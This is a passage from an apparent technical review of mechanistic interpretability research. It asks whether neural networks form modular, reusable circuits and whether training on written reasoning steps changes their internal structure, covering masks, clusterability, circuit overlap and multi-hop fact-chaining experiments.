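*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained small networks on several rules at once, then extracted a part of the network for each rule. Each part did better on its own rule than on the others, though the parts shared some structure. A tiny transformer gave similar results.

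### A mask can find a part that the model does not use

The method's main weakness is that searching for a mask is itself a kind of training. With millions of weights to choose from, the search may build an adder from weights that never worked together in the original model. It can even find subnetworks that perform well in networks with random, untrained weights.

Lepori and colleagues checked for this by repeating their search on untrained networks, and it again found parts that did one subtask better than the other. For ResNet50, the kept scores of trained and untrained networks did not differ significantly on any of the six image subtasks, although with three networks per task the test could detect only a large difference. A positive kept score is therefore weak evidence that a network learned separate parts.

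Removal scores distinguished trained from untrained networks better, differing significantly on three of the six image subtasks and on all four language subtasks. In untrained ResNets, deleting the part reduced accuracy on both subtasks to the level of guessing, except for both parts of the "inside and touching" task and the counting part described above.

Even this comparison somewhat favours the trained networks. For each trained network and subtask, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of mask settings and chose the one with the strongest sign of modularity on validation data. They applied those settings to the untrained networks without a new search. An experiment on decomposition training should run a separate search of the same size for every version of the model. Otherwise, the version tuned most carefully may look the most modular.

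As another check, Csordás and colleagues masked only about half of a network's layers. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case, which suggests that the masks had mostly preserved the original computation. The exception was the largest feedforward network on the double-addition task.

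That task also showed why removing weights can mislead. When Csordás and colleagues deleted one pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, the network still got around 90% of both sums right. It seemed to contain several subnetworks that could each do the addition, so deleting the one that a mask picked out would do little harm.

### Whether the weights divide into clusters

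Clusterability avoids the search for a mask by ignoring subtasks altogether. It measures how cleanly a network's weights divide into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. An algorithm divides the graph into groups X₁ to X_k, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the division:

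n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), adds up the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so it counts each internal connection twice. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division between groups. Suppose two groups each have internal connections of total strength 45, and the connections between them have total strength 10. Each volume is 2 × 45 + 10 = 100, and the n-cut is 10/100 + 10/100 = 0.2. If the internal strength were 25 and the strength between groups 50, each volume would still be 100, but the n-cut would be 1.

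Filan and colleagues divided the neurons of small image classifiers into 12 groups and measured the n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses between groups. The n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, 10.02 after training on handwritten digits, and 8.88 after pruning removed 90% of the weights, so about 74% of connection strength still crossed between groups after pruning. An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

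Pruning can lower the n-cut even when a network has learned nothing. Filan and colleagues trained networks on random images with random labels, and the networks did no better than guessing. Pruning still reduced the n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34. Shuffling the pruned weights within each layer gave almost the same value, 9.33, so the drop came from having fewer connections, not from how training had arranged them.

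Comparing each network with a version whose weights have been shuffled corrects for this. The pruned digit classifiers divided into clusters more cleanly than their shuffled versions, scoring 8.88 against 9.18, where lower is cleaner. But so did networks that had memorised 3,000 random images, which scored 8.75 against 9.15. Random labels have no meaningful subtasks to separate, so a network can divide into clusters more cleanly than chance even if those clusters don't match subtasks a person would recognise.

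The structure of the task may still have some effect. Filan and colleagues trained networks to give the sum, modulo 10, of two digits shown side by side, a task that lets a network process each half of the image separately. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of shuffled networks. The difference was 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. With pictures of clothing, the gap between the two tasks was much smaller. Finding out what clusters do requires testing them, for example by disabling them one at a time. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) did this and found some evidence that clusters are more specialised than random groups of neurons.

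### When a built-in division produces specialised parts

Clusters that form during training may not have separate functions, so a designer could try building separate parts into the network. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two recurrent networks of 100 neurons each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The combined network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could specialise in its own digit, because the only information it needed about the other digit was whether it was odd or even.

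They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the two halves that were present. Q, a standard measure of structural modularity, equals (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which ranges from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. To measure specialisation, they used weight masks, retrained the output of each half to name one of the digits, and checked which digit each half's activity followed.

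On the last two measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. The mask measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q passed about 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35 looks clearly divided on a wiring diagram but could have almost no specialisation.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, then looked for the conditions that do produce specialised halves. Specialisation was stronger when the two digits varied independently, when each half received only its own digit, and when neurons or connections were scarce. If both halves received both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both. Large language models have far more capacity than these networks, so scarcity may do less to make them specialise, though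 results from a network with a few dozen neurons can't establish that.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, analyse mathematically how closely a division has to match the task. They study linear networks, for which they can work out the whole course of learning. In their tasks, every object has general features, such as size, shape and colour, and its own label. Some of the correct outputs depend only on the general features, but a network can also produce them by memorising the labels.

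Three features with two values each give eight objects, and a network must be trained on all eight to learn the complete mapping. If it separately learns the part that depends on general features, three randomly chosen objects are enough to learn that part 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. Jarvis and colleagues prove that undivided networks never learn to rely on the general features alone in these tasks, even though they could. Divided networks can learn to do so, but only when the division exactly matches the structure of the task. The researchers found that the result also held for a nonlinear network that labels handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

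If the theory also applies to language models, decomposition training would give a model the right division into subtasks but not the separate modules that these networks needed to make use of it.

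## Testing whether models reuse the same circuit when a subtask recurs

A network needs only one adder to solve both (9 + 17) × 6 and 6 × (9 + 17). If the steps in written solutions carry over to a model's internal computation, a model trained on many solutions containing the same addition should use the same circuit for it each time. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks on answers alone, and those networks learned a separate adder for each pair of inputs. Language models train on far more varied problems, and researchers have looked for reuse in them by comparing the circuits for different tasks.

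### How to compare two circuits

The first step is to find each circuit. Ordinary activation patching can show that an attention head affects the answer, but not whether it does so directly or through later heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to distinguish direct from indirect effects. They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and saved the activations. They then reran the first prompt with one head's output taken from the second, and held the later heads at their values from the first so that none could pass on the change. The heads with the largest direct effect on the answer form the last stage of the circuit. Repeating the procedure with those heads as the target finds the heads that feed them, and further repetitions find earlier stages.

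The researcher can then compute how much two circuits, A and B, have in common:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a network has 400 heads and each circuit has 20, with 10 in common. The circuits contain 30 different heads in total, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Two random sets of 20 heads would share 20 × 20 / 400 = 1 head on average, for an overlap of about 0.03. But if each circuit had 200 heads, two random sets would share about 100 out of 300, and the overlap would again be 0.33. The same overlap can therefore be strong evidence of sharing or no evidence at all, depending on the size of the circuits.

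*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tests whether circuits overlap more than sets of heads drawn at random from the whole network, and also uses a stricter random draw that takes layers into account. The stricter test matters because the most important heads for many tasks may be in the same few layers. Two circuits would then overlap more than random sets from the whole network, even if they shared no subtask.

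Overlap also depends on how the researcher decides which heads belong to a circuit. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that in Gemma-9B, an open model from Google, the circuits for grammar and arithmetic shared about 20% of their heads when weaker heads were included, but hardly any of their strongest heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that a high overlap between sets of attention heads fell sharply once ties between equally scored heads were broken at random.

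A second test is to run one task with the other task's circuit. The researcher gives the model a problem from task A and replaces all activity outside circuit B with activity from a corrupted version of the problem, which has a different answer. If m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, the result is

F = (m with circuit B − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

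If m is 6 on the clean problem, −2 on the corrupted one and 4 with circuit B, then F = (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so circuit B preserves three quarters of the difference in m between the two problems. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) recommends this kind of test as well as measuring overlap, because two circuits can share components without being able to do each other's task.

### Two tasks that share most of their heads

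Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model from OpenAI. In one, the model had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. The other described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to pick one word from a short list and copy it, though the texts have little else in common.

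In both circuits, some heads detected a repeated word, which was Tom in the first task and the name of the object in the second, and later "mover" heads copied the answer. The circuits differed mainly in their middle steps. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steered the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas in the colour task a different group of heads passed them information about which object the question was about.

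The name circuit had 29 heads and the colour circuit had 28. They shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, an overlap of 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets of these sizes would share only about two. The overlap was much lower for two other tasks, predicting a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital, where between 17% and 25% of the components also belonged to the name or colour circuit. Merullo and colleagues warn against treating any of these percentages as exact, because there is no settled rule for which components belong to a circuit.

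They then tested whether the missing part of the name circuit could help with colours. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour problems right. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help rule out the wrong ones. The researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and one other head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

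So the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works on very different text, which is better evidence of a reusable part than overlap alone. However, the model did not use the inhibition heads properly on its own. The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, and working that out is most of the task.

In larger versions of GPT-2, the two tasks shared fewer of their most important heads. Of the top ten for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none were the same in GPT-2 XL. But several heads that GPT-2 XL used for names behaved the same way on the colour task, though they were not among the most important there. Two tasks can therefore share a method even when their most important heads differ, and larger networks have more capacity to carry out the same method in several places.

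### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied operations that are closer to the steps of a decomposition. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string of symbols, such as copying it, reversing it, repeating it or swapping its first and last symbols. The training data paired each instruction, including those that combined several operations, with its final output.

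They found the circuits with masks like the weight masks described earlier, but applied to the network's activity. Each mask kept the activity that one operation needed and replaced the rest with its average value. They checked the method on small transformers built by hand to run known programs, and it recovered every neuron that the programs used.

Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30, which may be close to chance for pairs of large circuits. The largest circuit, for placing one string before another, kept 39% of the network's activity, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.24. Random circuits the size of the copy circuit (about 13%) and the repeat circuit (about 20%) would overlap by only 0.09.

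The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. But the reverse circuit got 96% of reversals right, 1% of swaps and no shifts. The three circuits seem to share some components, but none seems to include the procedure for another's task.

Copying gives the clearest sign of reuse. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the other circuits. The repeat circuit could also copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat. We would expect this if repeating a string used a more basic copying operation.

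These tests can mislead if two operations often give the same output. Swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that copies will get the middle right. On swap problems, the copy circuit's output had a similarity of 0.64 to the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

Mondorf and colleagues also tested unions of circuits, which keep all the activity that was in either one. On the echo task, which is to repeat only the last symbol of a string, the repeat circuit got 6% of problems right and the reverse circuit got none, but their union got 78%. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. But combining circuits could also make performance worse, and the union of the swap and reverse circuits got only 45% of reversals right.

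The 78% result could simply reflect the size of the combined circuit. The full model already got 99.9% of echo problems right, and a larger circuit restores more of the full model. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen activity to the repeat circuit, in place of the reverse circuit, would test whether the reverse circuit contributed anything beyond size.

### Shared components without a shared subtask

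In larger language models, different tasks can share components because nearly every task uses them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. Circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.56 between tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit.

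Much of the overlap came from MLPs, which made up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so addition and a science question can depend on the same MLP but use different neurons in it. When Li and Subramani built circuits from single neurons, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they also varied from one example to the next. Typically, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 4% of a single example's circuit. For circuits built from whole components, the figure was 89%.

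The search method also made a large difference. Two methods for finding whole-component circuits produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, which is lower than the overlap one of the methods found between circuits for different tasks. A comparison of differently trained models should therefore use the same method for every model, and preferably repeat the whole comparison with a second method.

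Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, got a more encouraging result by comparing the connections between components. In five language models, they found similar circuits for arithmetic written in numerals, as in "2 * 1 + 3", and in words, as in "two times one plus three". The models used different circuits to spell out the same expressions without calculating them. Arithmetic and grammar circuits were also largely separate, even when both tasks required working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together.

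These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani, since two tasks can use the same MLP through different connections. The results suggest that ordinary language models reuse arithmetic circuits when the wording changes. They don't show that the models have a separate circuit for addition, because every calculation had three terms and mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication.

A model can use noticeably different circuits for different addition problems. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B by how much disabling it changed the model's performance on addition. He repeated this for all 64 pairings of number lengths from one to eight digits, then compared how the connections ranked. The pairings fell into about five groups, depending on which number was longer and by how much. Putting the longer number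 second instead of first changed the circuit, and in some cases changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. All the pairings shared some important connections. A model with one general adder should reuse its circuit more consistently than this, so decomposition training could help.

### Separate stages without separate heads

A network can also divide a task by depth, with early layers handling one subtask and later layers the next. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) found this division in 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each task required the model to understand a request and then find the answer. The tasks came from six types of problem: answering questions about a story, translation, recalling facts, keeping track of variables, continuing a pattern and reading code.

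The researchers tested whether copying the model's internal activity from one prompt into another would carry over the question. For example, the first prompt contains a story set in Valencia and a question about which city it is set in, while the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the character's name. When the researchers copied the activity at the last token, in a middle layer, from the first prompt into the second, the model answered "Paris", which is the answer to the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. Copying from a very early layer left the answer as "Bob", and copying from a late layer changed it to "Valencia".

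The researchers tested this swap on 106 pairs of model and task, using only tasks the model could already solve. In 98 of them, the model gave the expected mixed answer with at least 70% of the probability it normally gave to correct answers. The swap worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the copied activity represented the meaning of the request and not just its position or wording.

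The division was also useful for correcting errors. The researchers added text to stories that made Pythia-12b, one of the open models, name the wrong city, and its accuracy fell to 15.5%. Copying in the request from a single human-checked prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%.

But when Variengien and Winsor looked more closely at Pythia-2.8b, a smaller model in the same family, they found no fixed set of heads that looked up the answer. The heads involved changed with superficial details of the prompt. One head helped retrieve the city's name when it was Cusco but did not contribute significantly for other cities. They conclude that the clear division between layers does not extend to single components, though they studied components in only one model and one kind of task.

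Whether such a model counts as modular depends on the size of the parts being considered. Its layers form two stages, and a researcher can replace the first stage's result with another and predict what the second stage will do with it. But this is not enough to meet the definition of a modular network used so far, because nobody has shown that either stage performs only one subtask or that removing it would leave other abilities intact. Attention heads can be removed one at a time, but in this model they don't correspond to subtasks.

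A network evaluating (a + b) × c might likewise always compute the sum by its middle layers and multiply in later ones, but use different heads to add 9 + 17 and 4 + 11. A researcher could then replace the sum with another value and predict the new answer, but would have no single adder to repair if the network added wrongly. Researchers who claim that decomposition training makes a model modular should therefore specify whether they mean its layers, heads or neurons.

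### Subtasks at different depths

In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for similar stages in two-step tasks. In one task, the model had to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" became "Slow". The prompt contained five examples of the task but never showed the intermediate answer, "slow". They tested 15 such tasks on four models, each with three to eight billion parameters.

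The main method was to stop models from attending to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, so that they could use only what they had picked up from the examples in earlier layers. When the block began early, models tended to give an intermediate answer such as "slow", and when it began later, they gave the full answer, "Slow". This suggests that they picked up the two subtasks at different layers, because otherwise they would have gone straight from failure to the full answer as the block moved later.

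They then copied the average activity from prompts for the combined task into prompts with no examples, to test whether this would make the model do just one of the subtasks. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means the model did as well as it does with examples, the average score for six of the tasks was 0.66 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores varied between subtasks. In the task above, finding opposites scored 0.92 and capitalising scored 0.24. The logit lens gave consistent results, with the intermediate answer strongest in the middle layers and the final answer overtaking it later.

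Yang and colleagues caution that they chose tasks with clearly different subtasks, which probably made the stages easier to separate. In a test with more realistic instructions, the stages for similar requirements were more intertwined. Addition and multiplication are more alike than finding opposites and capitalising, so their stages may be harder to distinguish. Even a clear order of stages would not show that each stage has its own weights.

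### Separate representations without labelled parts

Training can separate information inside a network even when the data doesn't label the parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated data from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, they combined one symbol from each process into a single token. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next token, without any labels showing that there were five processes.

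To predict well, the network has to keep track of the likely state of each process. Each of the five processes had three dimensions, so the activity of a network that represented every combination of states would need to vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 independent directions, while a network that tracked the processes separately would need only two directions for each, or 10 in total.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. The directions for different processes were close to perpendicular, so changing the information about one process would barely affect the others. Larger networks gave similar results, even though they had enough room to represent every combination.

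The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made tracking the parts separately less accurate than tracking their combinations. The networks still moved to about 10 dimensions early in training. When many tokens were random, they later used more dimensions and made better predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward representing parts separately, even when this makes their predictions worse.

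The experiment used small networks and artificial data. It examined how a network stores information, not which weights process it, so the same heads and MLPs could update all five processes. Still, because of its result, finding the sum and the multiplier in separate directions would be weak evidence for decomposition training, since ordinary training might also have separated them.

### Prompting for steps

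Sun also ran a preliminary test of whether writing steps makes a model's circuits more consistent. The models judged whether statements about sports were plausible, such as a claim that a named footballer scored a touchdown. Sun divided the statements at random into five groups and found a circuit for each. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the five circuits were significantly more alike when the prompt led the model to reason in steps than when it contained only solved examples without steps.

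The groups were random, so they did not correspond to different subtasks, as Sun acknowledges. The test measured how much circuits varied between samples of the same task, not whether the model reused a circuit for a particular step. Both models were also more accurate with steps, which could make their circuits more consistent. If the written steps left less work for the pass that gave the verdict, that pass could also become more uniform without becoming more modular, as the offloading hypothesis predicts.

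Prompting does not change a model's weights, so it can lead the model to use a circuit it already has but can't create a new one.

### What a trained model has to exceed

Models with no special training on decompositions already have much of the structure that carry-over predicts. Even the string-editing network and the network that tracked five processes developed shared components and separate representations, though neither ever saw a worked solution. Structure in a model trained on steps therefore supports carry-over only to the extent that it exceeds what the same model develops when trained without steps.

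To measure reuse, a researcher could extend the experiment with (a + b) × c modulo 23 to include problems written as c × (a + b). The researcher would separately find an addition circuit for each format, along with a multiplication circuit, all the same size. Evidence of reuse would require the two addition circuits to overlap more with each other than with the multiplication circuit. The numbers below are invented.

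| Invented result | Addition in both formats | Addition and multiplication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Valid steps, no extra reuse | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Valid steps, extra reuse | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

In the last two rows, the two addition circuits overlap by 0.75, compared with 0.60 in the answer-only model. But in the middle row, addition and multiplication also overlap more, so the model may be using the same components for everything. Only the last row suggests that training on steps led the model to reuse an adder. To confirm this, the researcher would run each addition circuit on addition problems in the other format and on multiplication problems. If the model reuses an adder, the circuit should still get the sums right but fail on the products. The filler and meaningless-steps models would need the same tests.

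## What training on steps changes inside small models

Testing for carry-over requires comparing transformers trained with steps to matching transformers trained without them, and three experiments from 2025 do this. The networks are small and learn from scratch on artificial problems. In the first experiment, the problems require chaining two facts. The second adds comparing, sorting and finding what several lists have in common. The third uses problems with one exponential nested inside another.

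### Chaining two facts in one pass

A person asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima recalls that Lima is the capital of Peru, then that Peru uses the sol. Peru is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to do both steps in a single forward pass, from questions and answers alone.

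The facts were generated at random so that the network could not guess them. There were 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts per entity, or 40,000 in total. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions, which chain two facts, used only 95% of them. The in-distribution test used new two-hop questions about those same facts. The out-of-distribution test used two-hop questions about the other 5%, which had appeared in training only individually.

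After about 14,000 updates to its weights, an eight-layer network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly. Up to then, its best score on new in-distribution questions was 9.2%. That score kept rising and was almost perfect after about 50 times as much training, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. On out-of-distribution questions, the network still scored zero after 2 million updates.

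Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing to see how the network answered. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact, and the bridge entity appeared in layer 5 at the position of the first relation ("capital of"). The upper layers combined it with the second relation ("currency") to look up the answer. The bridge entity was already readable there when grokking began, but it had very little effect on the answer then, probably because the network was still relying on memorised answers. A researcher who only probed for the bridge entity at that stage would have wrongly concluded that the network was already answering in two steps.

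The model probably switched to two lookups because they take less storage. The main run had 7.2 two-hop training questions for every in-distribution fact, so memorising meant storing about 274,000 answers as well as the 40,000 facts. Looking up one fact after the other takes at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 entries. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the method that needs less storage, and a larger penalty sped up grokking.

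The network needs two copies of a fact because the second lookup happens in later layers, which have different weights. Csordás and colleagues had expected this problem for any calculation in which one step needs the result of another. The need for a second copy also explains the out-of-distribution failure. The bridge entity still appeared in layer 5 for those questions, but training had never required the upper layers to store facts that were not the second hop of a training question. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* also found that success on the second hop depends on which combinations the training questions contain.

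Two further results support this explanation. When the task was to compare two entities, the network could look up both values at once in the same layers, and it succeeded out of distribution. When Wang and colleagues gave the first four layers the same weights as the last four, the network slowly learned to chain the out-of-distribution facts too, without training on any written steps.

### Writing out the bridge entity

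In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) reproduced the answer-only result with the same eight-layer design and the same numbers of entities and relations. They then trained a second network to write the bridge entity before the answer. It was almost perfect on new in-distribution questions within about 4,000 updates, and it also learned to answer out-of-distribution ones. Even a two-layer version averaged 99.4% on out-of-distribution questions over three runs.

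They describe the advantage with a formula:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, bridge) × P(bridge | question)

The sum runs over all possible bridge entities. Training on steps teaches the network the two probabilities on the right separately, while answer-only training teaches it only the result on the left. The formula doesn't describe which parts of the network make these predictions.

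To study those parts, Yao and colleagues used the logit lens and causal tracing, and found a circuit with two stages. In the first, the network looks up the bridge entity, which appears at the position of the second relation, in layer 3 for in-distribution questions and layer 5 for out-of-distribution ones. In the second, the network uses the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that training on steps makes the network internalise them, with one stage in the circuit for each step in the text.

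The number of stages is weak evidence for the carry-over hypothesis, because it follows from the output format. A network that writes two tokens makes two forward passes, so its circuit will have two stages joined by the written token. The format also explains the three-stage circuit that Yao and colleagues found after adding three-hop questions to the training data. The hypothesis is about parts within the network, and both stages of the two-stage circuit run through the same eight layers.

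The second pass is more informative. Causal tracing showed that the answer depended on the second relation and the written bridge entity but not on the first fact. So the network used the bridge entity instead of ignoring it and working out the answer from the question. This is good evidence against the cover hypothesis for this task.

Yao and colleagues also emphasize the layer at which the bridge entity appears, which is layer 3 in the network trained with steps and layer 5 in the answer-only network. They say the earlier appearance could leave more layers for the second hop. However, the measurement comes from the second relation in the network trained with steps and from the first relation in the answer-only network. Later text can't affect the activity at the first relation, so that activity is the same as if the question had ended there, and both networks learned to answer that shorter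 question with the bridge entity. At the second relation, only the network trained with steps has to produce the bridge entity, while the other has to produce the final answer. A fair comparison would measure both networks at both positions.

Spare layers can't explain the better results. After layer 3, the first pass only carries the bridge entity to the output, and the second lookup starts at the first layer of a new pass. Out of distribution, the bridge entity appears no earlier than layer 5, yet the network still answers correctly.

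A better explanation is that the second pass uses the same weights as the first, so the network can reuse a single copy of each fact. When the network learns a single fact, the entity comes before the relation ("Peru, currency"), but in the second pass the relation comes first ("currency, Peru"). The network had never practised the second order on the out-of-distribution facts, but it could still find the answer. This makes it more flexible than Csordás and colleagues' networks, which had separate adders.

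### Running the network twice without a written step

If the written token creates the two stages, removing it should show how much the network can do without it. Yao and colleagues replaced the bridge entity with a blank "mask" token and doubled the network's depth by running its eight layers twice with the same weights. They report that the correct answer then appeared at the mask's position in the last layer, but they don't give an accuracy.

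This suggests that the network doesn't need the bridge entity as text, since its internal activity can carry the result from one run to the next. But it still goes through its layers twice, so the test doesn't show that training on steps taught the network to do both hops in a single pass. The result fits better with Wang and colleagues' finding that a network trained only on answers can also chain unfamiliar facts when its upper and lower layers share weights. Both networks use the same weights twice, though only one was trained on steps.

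After training on one-hop and two-hop questions, the network could not answer three-hop questions directly, even though these require only one more lookup. It succeeded when Yao and colleagues split each three-hop question into two overlapping two-hop questions. The network could look up facts in the patterns it had practised, but it had not learned a general procedure of repeating the lookup until no relations were left. When the researchers added three-hop questions to the training data, accuracy rose above 90% both in and out of distribution.

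### Training on steps with errors

Yao and colleagues then put errors into the training steps of two-layer networks. In some of the two-hop examples, they replaced the bridge entity, the final answer or both with a random entity. The table gives accuracy on new two-hop questions, with the in-distribution score first and the out-of-distribution score second.

| Training examples with an error | Wrong answer after a correct bridge | Wrong bridge before a correct answer |
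|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.0%, 97.8% | 53.3%, 51.3% |
| 20% | 95.1%, 77.6% | 10.6%, 7.5% |
| 40% | 86.6%, 49.1% | 1.8%, 0.3% |

Wrong bridge entities did far more damage than wrong answers, and having both wrong was about as bad as having only the bridge wrong. This is further evidence against cover. If the network had computed the answer by a separate route, wrong bridge entities should have done little harm, because the answers that followed them were correct. But part of the damage may have another cause, since an example that goes from a wrong bridge entity to a correct answer also trains the network on a false fact about the second hop.

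When only the answers were wrong, the circuit for the first stage developed fairly well, and most of the damage was in the circuit for the second. Supporters of decomposition training would hope for this result, because an error in one step mainly affected that step's computation.

One example from Yao and colleagues is less encouraging. In a network trained with 5% of its data corrupted, they traced a mistake to a single training example with the wrong bridge entity. The network still gave the right answer when tested on that first fact alone. But when the same fact was the first hop of a two-hop question, its output favored the wrong entity, whatever the second relation was. If the network had a single part for looking up facts and used it the same way every time, it should have given the same entity in both cases.

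Errors mattered much less in a pretrained model. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. It scored 69.4% on grade-school word problems after training on correct solutions, and 68.8% after training on solutions whose mathematical expressions were skipped or wrong throughout. Qwen had presumably already learned arithmetic and learned mainly the format from the solutions. The small networks could learn to chain facts only from their training examples. Yao and colleagues did not examine Qwen's circuits, so the two-stage result applies only to the small networks.

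### Four tasks with and without steps

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues tested whether training on steps has the same effect on different kinds of problems. They trained 12-layer transformers on facts about 1,000 invented entities. As in the previous experiments, the training data included every fact, but its questions that combined facts covered only 90% of the entities. The tests used the other 10%.

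There were four tasks, each with its own kind of trace:

- In comparison, the network had to find the entity with the highest or lowest value of an attribute, such as height. The trace listed each entity's value.
- In sorting, it had to put the entities in order, and the trace again listed their values.
- In composition, it had to follow a chain of relations, and the trace gave the bridge entities.
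- In intersection, it had to find the one entity that met several conditions. The trace listed all the entities that met each condition, and in some versions also counted how often they appeared.

The table shows out-of-distribution results for the runs with the most training questions. On familiar entities, all the networks scored 100%.

| Task | Correct answers, trained with steps | Correct answers, answer-only | Correct traces |
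|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of 3 entities | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Sorting 3 entities | 92% | 18% | 99% |
| Sorting 4 entities | 83% | 4% | 98% |
| Composition of 2 relations | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Intersection of 2 conditions | 1% | 0% | 93% |
| Intersection of 3 conditions | 7% | 0% | 84% |

The answer-only networks sorted no better than chance, which gives a completely correct order 17% of the time for three entities and 4% of the time for four. The composition result agrees with those of Wang and Yao and their colleagues, as does the small difference on comparison, where an answer-only network can look up all the values in parallel.

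Training on steps fails most clearly on intersection. In one version, the trace listed only the entities that met each condition. The network wrote these lists perfectly for unfamiliar entities but found the entity the lists had in common only 1% of the time. The steps covered the lookups but left the hardest part, comparing the lists, to the pass that produced the answer. Adding a count to the trace did not solve the problem. A valid decomposition can therefore still leave a subtask that the network can't learn.

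The type of network matters too. Pengmei and colleagues trained a Mamba model, which does not use attention, on the comparison task. It had about as many parameters as the transformer but failed completely on unfamiliar entities, with or without steps.

They also found that a single curve describes how accuracy A rises with the number of updates t:

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(−s(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

Here L is the highest accuracy the network reaches, t₀ is the number of updates it takes to get halfway there, and s sets how steep the rise is. When the task was to find the highest of three values, in runs with fewer training questions, the network trained with steps had an L of 94% and a t₀ of 16,000 updates, compared with 60% and 120,000 updates for the answer-only network. Pengmei and colleagues compare steps to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering the barrier to it. The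 analogy describes the speed of learning and doesn't imply any particular change inside the network.

### When answers improve before traces

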